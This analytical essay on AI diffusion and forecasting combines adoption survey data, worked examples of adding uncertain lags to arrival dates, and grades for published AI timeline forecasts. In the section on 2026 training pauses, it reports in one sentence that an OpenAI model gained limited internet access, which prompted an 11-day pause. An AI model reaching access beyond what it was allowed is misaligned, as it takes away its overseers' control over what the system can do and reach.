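According to *Lab vs. Life*, the essay it critiques argues that each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. This may overstate how closely progress depends on deployment. By September 2026, AI could solve nearly all the hardest FrontierMath problems, though most American firms were still not using it. Developers didn't have to wait for customers, because a computer could check the answers. The claim is more plausible for work such as nursing or running a building site, where mistakes show up only once the AI is in use.

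*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. A technology that will take 30 years to transform the economy may look much the same in its third year as one that will take ten.

### Reasons AI could spread faster

Factories could not run electric motors until power stations and cables were built, whereas AI runs over networks that people already have. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Existing networks remove one cause of delay, since American factories did wait for cheap power. But they don't remove the cause that David and Wright emphasise, which is that owners already had working factories that weren't designed for electricity. Offices with old software, contracts and habits are in a similar position.

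Unlike an electric motor, AI could also do some of the reorganising. An AI agent can study how a firm handles its orders, rewrite the software and produce a training course for each employee. Some projects that used to take a large firm years might then take months. AI helps less when the obstacle is a conflict of interest. A manager may oppose a new procedure that makes their department unnecessary, however good the plan is.

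New firms may not have to reorganise at all. An insurer founded in 2026 can design its work around AI from the start and undercut older rivals, much as the factories of the 1920s could leave out the shafts. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Its survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found that younger firms were more likely to use AI. The paper also notes that Americans have been starting businesses much faster since 2021 than before the pandemic, and faster still since early 2025, though AI may not be the reason.

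New firms still need time to grow. If AI-built firms began with 0.1% of an industry's sales and doubled their share every year, they would reach half in about nine years. Few industries have shifted to new firms that quickly. Amazon began selling books online in 1995, yet 30 years later all online sales made up only about 16% of American retail sales. In electricity supply or hospital care, a new firm may need a licence and billions of dollars before it can serve its first customer.

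The remaining reply, and the most important for science, is that a breakthrough needs very few users. A single group in Vienna used AlphaFold to find a protein that sperm need for fertilisation, and a laboratory could discover a drug with AI even if no other laboratory used it. This reply doesn't weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the economy, but it greatly limits which forecasts the argument applies to.

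### Use, depth of use and effect

The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) quotes Altman, who has good reason to promote AI, as saying that adoption feels "surprisingly slow" given what is possible. Whether he is right depends on what he means by adoption, because many people can use a product without using it much, and even heavy use may not change a firm's results.

Measured by use alone, AI has spread very fast. Altman said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of the firms in their survey used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The US Census Bureau's figures for American firms are much lower, at about 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. Estimates of how many firms use AI vary more than tenfold between studies, depending on when researchers ask, which firms they include and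 how they word the question, so the Census Bureau's figures are useful mainly for showing how fast use is growing.

Technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a steady rate. In the Census figures, that ratio rose by about 28% in eight months. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029 and 90% by 2035. These dates are rough because rounding in the two percentages could put the date for half of firms anywhere from early 2029 to early 2031. The figures also count light use, such as a bakery writing its adverts with a chatbot.

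More than two-thirds of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours. Even if AI doubled what an executive got done in that time, it would raise their output over a 45-hour week by about 3%. The executives' employees may use AI more or less than they do.

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Customers are also paying much more for AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $40 billion in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. The combined total is large for such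 young companies, but only about 0.1% of the world's output. Revenue reflects what customers hope to gain as well as what they have gained, and firms may stop paying if the benefits don't appear.

AI has had little effect on firms' results so far. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said the same about employment. They answered before the models of 2026 came out, and AI was far weaker for much of those three years. But in McKinsey's more recent survey, the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings was 37%, the same as a year earlier.

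Executives do expect more, predicting on average that AI would raise their firm's productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. American executives predicted 2.25%. The average is less than half a percentage point a year, while productivity in factories grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s as they electrified. Executives know their own firms well, but they may not foresee how much AI will improve. Yotzov and colleagues also left out firms that don't exist yet, where much of the change would happen if the new-firm argument is right.

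Average effects can hide large changes for particular workers. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50%. This fits the diffusion argument, because a client who hires a translator for each document can switch to AI the next day without reorganising anything. They also cite an estimate that AI had cut the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the jobs most exposed to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19% in August 2026. But a Danish study found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment as of 2024.

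Existing networks therefore explain why use spread quickly, but not why the effects are slow. It is too early to judge whether AI can do much of the reorganising. The share of large firms expanding their use of agents rose by 13 percentage points in a year, while the share of firms seeing any effect on earnings didn't change, which counts against a very fast transformation. But one year is a short time for a large firm, and the J-curve predicts weak results while firms are still investing.

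So far the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor over anyone who expected capable AI to transform most firms within a year or two, but it can't yet distinguish a lag of ten years from one of 30. The next few surveys will help if they include the same questions, because a rapid transformation would soon raise the share of firms with higher earnings or let new firms take a noticeable share of sales from old ones.

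### Which outcomes need wide diffusion

Some of the outcomes that people expect from AI depend on millions of users, while others depend on a few laboratories.

| Outcome | Who has to change how they work |
|---|---|
| A proof or scientific discovery | One research team |
| Much more capable AI | A few AI companies and their suppliers |
| Approval of an AI-designed drug | The drug's maker, the hospitals that test it and a regulator |
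| A disease becoming rare | Doctors, insurers and patients, who must use the treatment but not the AI |
| Large job losses in one occupation | Most of the employers or clients in that occupation |
| A lasting jump in economic growth | Firms in most large industries |

A forecast of when AI will discover a drug, or when a regulator will approve it, shouldn't include a delay like the decades that factories took to electrify. Hospitals and regulators could speed up trials by changing their procedures, but this would involve a few hundred institutions, not the whole economy. A disease becomes rare only if the treatment reaches the people who need it, so the relevant history for that milestone is how earlier medicines spread.

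Some social effects require many users but don't require organisations to change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of AI companions, whose popularity surprised most observers. People could start talking to a chatbot without waiting for their employers to act.

Economic growth is at the other extreme. If AI doubled output overnight in industries that make up 10% of the economy and changed nothing else, total output would rise by about 10%, and growth would then return to its old rate unless other industries followed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even the internet, which spread to billions of people, barely affected growth. The United States spends only about 3.5% of its output on research and development, so AI could transform most of the country's laboratories years before the growth figures changed much.

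## Combining the estimates into a dated forecast

A forecaster who has estimated how long a clinical trial takes, or how long firms take to reorganise, still has to add that lag to the date when the AI arrives. Both estimates are uncertain, and adding the best guess for each often gives a date that is too early.

### Arrival plus lag, worked by hand

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI able to run a research programme is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2045, and that the first treatment it discovers is equally likely to reach patients 5, 10 or 25 years later. These numbers are invented. If the lag does not depend on the arrival date, all nine combinations of date and lag are equally likely.

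| Arrival | Lag of 5 years | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2033 | 2038 | 2053 |
| 2032 | 2037 | 2042 | 2057 |
| 2045 | 2050 | 2055 | 2070 |

Adding the median lag of 10 years to the median arrival date of 2032 gives 2042. But the median of the nine results is 2050, and only one, 2033, falls by 2035.

The medians don't add because each list has one value much higher than the others, the 2045 arrival in one and the 25-year lag in the other. Four of the nine cases include neither value. The other five include at least one, and all five end in 2050 or later. A forecast with more successive uncertain steps has more chances of a long delay.

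Adding the average lag of about 13 years to the average arrival date of 2035 gives 2048, which is also the average of the nine results. But 2048 is a poor summary, because none of the results falls between 2042 and 2050.

### When early AI also means a short lag

Now suppose that earlier arrivals always come with shorter lags. Only three cases remain: 2028 plus 5 years, 2032 plus 10, and 2045 plus 25. They give treatment dates of 2033, 2042 and 2070, with a median of 2042. The chance of a treatment by 2035 triples, from one in nine to one in three, even though the arrival dates and the lags haven't changed.

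A feedback loop in AI research is a reason to expect this kind of correlation. If the return to research effort, r, is high, AI companies will probably automate their research sooner, and their systems will also improve faster afterwards. But the loop only shortens the parts of the lag that better AI can speed up, such as designing a molecule. It gives little reason to expect a shorter 52-week trial, so a medical forecast should assume a correlation well below 1.

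An early arrival could also mean a longer lag. If AI arrived in 2028, few laboratory robots and few regulators would be ready for it, though there might be plenty of both by 2045. A forecaster who counts a weaker system as AGI will also give an earlier arrival and a longer lag. If the earliest arrival went with the longest lag and the latest with the shortest, the results would be 2053, 2042 and 2050, with none by 2035.

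A forecaster unsure how strong the correlation is can mix the cases. With even odds between independence and perfect correlation, the chance of a treatment by 2035 is halfway between 1/9 and 1/3, which is 2/9 or about 22%, and the median is 2042. A computer can do the same with realistic numbers by drawing thousands of pairs of arrival dates and lags.

### Errors that move the date

People often mistake a first case for general use. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. A first case came in 2017, when Stanford researchers reported that their program CheXNet had beaten the average of four radiologists, by one measure, at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. A radiologist reads many kinds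 of scan, carries out procedures and advises other doctors, so a program that excels at one kind of scan replaces only part of the job.

Another mistake is to add the durations of steps that can overlap. If a trial takes five years and the company spends three of those years building the factory, patients wait five years, not eight. Companies normally finish one phase of trials before paying for the next, but in 2020 the developers of COVID-19 vaccines overlapped the phases, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. Early that year, people who doubted a vaccine could come quickly had pointed out that the fastest one until then, against mumps, had taken about four years.

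Overlapping steps can still cause long delays. Suppose two independent steps start together, and each has a 50% chance of taking two years and a 50% chance of taking ten. Because both have to finish, there is a 75% chance that the total is ten years.

It is easy to drop the condition when restating a conditional forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel for the chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050. The institute left out the condition in one of its headings, writing that experts have "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

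With the condition restored, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). On the same condition, the panel gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, which is 60% overall (0.8 × 0.75). A straight line between those two overall chances reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the heading suggests. These results are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers.

Many forecasts also leave out the possibility that people will deliberately slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, admitted in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that it had been unclear about this. Its supporting notes implied that its dates allowed for government intervention, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed the opposite. The group now forecasts what will happen if AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible", so a forecast of actual dates has to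 add any deliberate delay.

### Pauses in 2026 and proposed speed limits

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August it said it had stopped two weeks of deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how long the delays were. In September it paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

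Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if its security work had not progressed enough by January. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

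These pauses add up to about 25 days at OpenAI and at least six weeks at Anthropic. A forecaster shouldn't add the two totals, because each company could keep working while the other waited. Even the longer total is tiny compared with a lag of 5 to 25 years.

A legal limit on the feedback loop could matter much more. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for a federal law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Hours later Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. In early December both were still proposals.

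In the toy example with perfect correlation, suppose such a law lengthened the shortest lag from 5 years to 10. The treatment dates would then be 2038, 2042 and 2070. The median would stay at 2042, but the chance of a treatment by 2035 would fall from one in three to zero. A forecaster who reports only the median could therefore miss the whole effect of the law.

### What the published forecasts date

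Published forecasts differ partly because they refer to different events. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is narrower than AGI and does not cover scientific research.

The group now prefers to date this milestone by the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version, the forecaster subtracts 1 from the speed-up and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, guesses that engineers are now twice as fast, that the remainder doubles every five months and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

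log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If AI now made engineers only 1.2 times as fast, the remainder would start at 0.2 and the wait would be 33 months, until spring 2029. That speed-up is the top of the range the update takes from a METR trial, and METR thinks the trial underestimated the speed-up. But Kokotajlo's doubling time relies partly on Anthropic's staff surveys, which METR has criticised, so the input could be wrong in either direction.

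The group's other two methods extrapolate time horizons and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo is more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, since he chose the inputs for all three by judgement, and the update concedes that its forecasters may have unknowingly favoured their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another member, thinks the full model is too confident. He lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

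The model gets from the automated coder to stronger AI by simulating many histories, each with its own arrival date and rate of progress afterwards. This accounts for the correlation between the two, because a strong feedback loop both brings the arrival date forward and speeds up later progress. The latest version also includes the time needed to train a new AI model before a software improvement can help, which makes very short gaps between the automated coder and stronger AI less likely.

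Halstead then manually adjusts how long AI takes to get from automated coding to matching top human experts at virtually all mental work. In a quarter of the histories, he sets a minimum of six months, in case research has slow steps that the model leaves out. In three-quarters of the histories, he caps the time at two, five or ten years, because the model omits AI's help with designing and making chips.

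*AI 2027* allowed nine months between a superhuman coder, in March 2027, and superintelligence, in December. According to The Gentle Light, a later revision moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and gave 2034 as a possible date for superintelligence, so the gap would be up to a few years. When a reader asked how long a superintelligence would need to cure all diseases or reverse ageing, a member of the group replied that the group had put much less effort into those predictions because they mattered less for decisions.

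The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when AGI, a broader milestone, would arrive. To qualify, an AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave a median date of 2047, close to the experts' 2050.

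The same panel also forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the century", such as electricity, but their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They evidently think AI can change society greatly before AGI arrives, so adding a lag to the date of AGI could date some outcomes too late.

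The panel has also underestimated the speed of progress on some short-term questions. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that in an earlier round the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Alpöge and Claude's proof came 14 years before that deadline. One early success doesn't prove a 60% forecast wrong, but it suggests that the experts' dates for mathematics were too late.

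Another survey, METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), asked about the pace of AI research instead of a level of ability. In it, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute is training computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

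The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by January 2027, so the pace at Anthropic, which recently doubled, would have to increase further soon. The acceleration would also have to show up in effective compute, which METR did not use to measure the doubling.

The two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%, when they imagined that AI was already beating human researchers on month-long projects. But they still disagreed about what would follow. The experts' median was above 18% for each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. That gap did not close when they imagined a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. Better evidence about AI research might therefore lead the groups to agree on when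 fast progress will come, but still disagree about how quickly it will affect the world.

The survey was small, and METR calls its results only suggestive, but they give another reason to expect the arrival date and the lag to be correlated. The experts considered fast progress more likely than the other group did, and they also expected larger effects. Someone who can't tell which group to trust should therefore consider a short lag somewhat more likely if the arrival is early.

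In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was that the first "weakly general" AI would arrive on 3 September 2027. To qualify, an AI must pass tests including a fairly easy version of the Turing test and an old Atari game. The median for the first "general" AI, which has to pass harder tests such as assembling a complicated model car, was November 2030. A year earlier, the median for the same question was June 2033, so the expected date moved forward by more than two and a half years.

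| Forecast | Event | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Halstead | Automated coder | Progress as fast as technically feasible | 60% by January 2030 |
| METR, a model by Thomas Kwa | AI does 99% of AI research and development | Depends on the model's assumptions | About 2032 |
| METR, 2025 survey | Threefold acceleration before 2029 | None | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
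| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Metaculus | General AI publicly announced | None | Median November 2030 |

The last two rows are twenty years apart partly because their definitions differ. The institute's definition covers every office profession, while a system could pass Metaculus's fixed list of tests and still do worse than a good accountant or lawyer. The condition on the 2050 date makes the true gap wider.

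### Questions that ask for the gap directly

On a few Metaculus questions, people estimate a lag directly, so the forecaster doesn't have to calculate it from two dates. In one of them, *After a (weak) AGI is created* (2021), they estimate how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. The table shows how the answers have changed.

| Month | Median gap in months | Lower and upper quartiles |
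|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1 and 141.6 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.2 and 120 |
| October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.5 and 135 |
| October 2026 | 28.1 | 8.5 and 117 |

The median gap has shortened by a third since late 2024, but the spread is still very wide. In the latest answers, forecasters give a one-in-four chance that the gap will be nearly ten years or more. In July 2025, they gave a 12% chance that it would exceed 50 years.

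These answers don't fit well with the dates for general AI. Adding 28.1 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI, even though an AI far better than people should also pass the tests for general AI. Part of the problem is that the sum of two medians is not generally the median of the sum. Treating the quartiles and median of each question as three equally likely values and taking the middle of the nine sums, as in the toy example, gives July 2030, which is still before the median for general AI. This method is crude, but it suggests that adding the medians explains only some of the conflict. The difference in who answered may also contribute, since in October 2026 the general AI question had about 1,900 forecasters and the gap question had 357.

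The forecast also depends on the choice of endpoint. Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created* (2020) is a forecast of the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle", a system that only answers questions. The median was 19.1 months in February 2025.

Metaculus has also asked what the world will be like five years after AGI, which is closer to what patients want to know. Its question *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024) requires the treatment to be widely available, so a first case would not count. In January 2025, 49 forecasters gave this a 35% chance, and by October, 88 forecasters gave it 65%. The later figure is hard to reconcile with the time that trials of a drug against ageing would take, unless regulators accepted a marker of ageing instead of evidence of longer lives.

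Forecasters gave more cautious answers to two other questions in the series. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, with quartiles of 3.4% and 11.6%. That is more than twice the usual rate, but well short of explosive growth. Their median forecast for deaths from infectious disease is 70.7 per 100,000 people a year, or about 6 million deaths a year in the population of 8.8 billion they expect by then. That is far from Amodei's forecast for infectious disease, so these forecasters either doubt his forecast or expect the treatments to reach people slowly.

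Only 14 people answered the question about infections, and 35 answered the one about growth. According to Metaculus' *5 years after AGI*, every question in the series also assumes that AGI has not caused human extinction. Quoting the 65% without stating that assumption would repeat the error in the heading about 2050.

### Grading forecasts that put events in order

When a forecast lists several events in order, people can check the early ones before the later ones are due. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that agents able to do real mental work had arrived that year. He expected systems that could find novel insights to arrive in 2026, and thought robots that could do real-world tasks might follow in 2027.

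Altman's forecast about agents hardly counts as a prediction, since programmers were already using them when he wrote it. His forecast for 2026 came true in mathematics with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The evidence in biology is weaker because credit for the enzyme system is disputed. Nobody can grade his forecast about robots yet, and its wording will make that difficult even at the end of 2027. Robots can already fold laundry, so on a loose reading he was right early, but working a full shift in an unfamiliar laboratory would be a much greater achievement.

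*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it gives many dates and quantities. Its authors estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they include and how they combine them. They calculate that at 75% of the pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They consider the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The scenario had Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and they cite an analysis that puts the gap at about four months.

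The group's predictions for the middle of 2026 were less accurate. As far as the group knows, the Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects and given priority to acquiring chips. American companies' security is weaker than in the scenario. The largest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI. One participant suggested that the group should perhaps have left public attention out, since it doesn't affect how fast AI improves, and noted that this would have shortened the forecasts.

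That suggestion may be reasonable, but it shows how much freedom authors have when they grade themselves. In Naam's comparison, based on real research tasks at OpenAI, progress is much further behind the scenario. The grades so far also cover only the period before AI takes over coding. Most of the scenario's dramatic events come later, when the feedback loop is supposed to strengthen, so a pace of 75% up to now is little evidence about whether superintelligence would follow a superhuman coder by nine months, as it does in the scenario.

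By its own measurements, OpenAI met the first of its two dated goals, the research intern, on time. The Gentle Light notes that Altman has said the company may miss the second, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

| Source of the forecast | Event | Date given | Grade in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Agents that do real mental work | 2025 | On time, but already happening |
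| Altman | Systems that find novel insights | 2026 | On time in mathematics, disputed in biology |
| Altman | Robots that do tasks in the real world | 2027 | Not due, and too vague to grade strictly |
| *AI 2027* | Large gains from AI in coding | Early 2026 | About on time, according to its authors |
| *AI 2027* | China unites its AI projects | Mid-2026 | Missed, as far as its authors know |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Not due, probably late on its authors' own estimate |
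| OpenAI | AI research intern | September 2026 | On time by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not due |

The events that happened on time are all things a model does on a computer, and in most cases an AI company built the model or judged the result. They are reasonable evidence that these forecasters can predict the next step in software, but they barely test whether anyone can predict a lag in medicine, because none of the graded events required a patient to take a drug.
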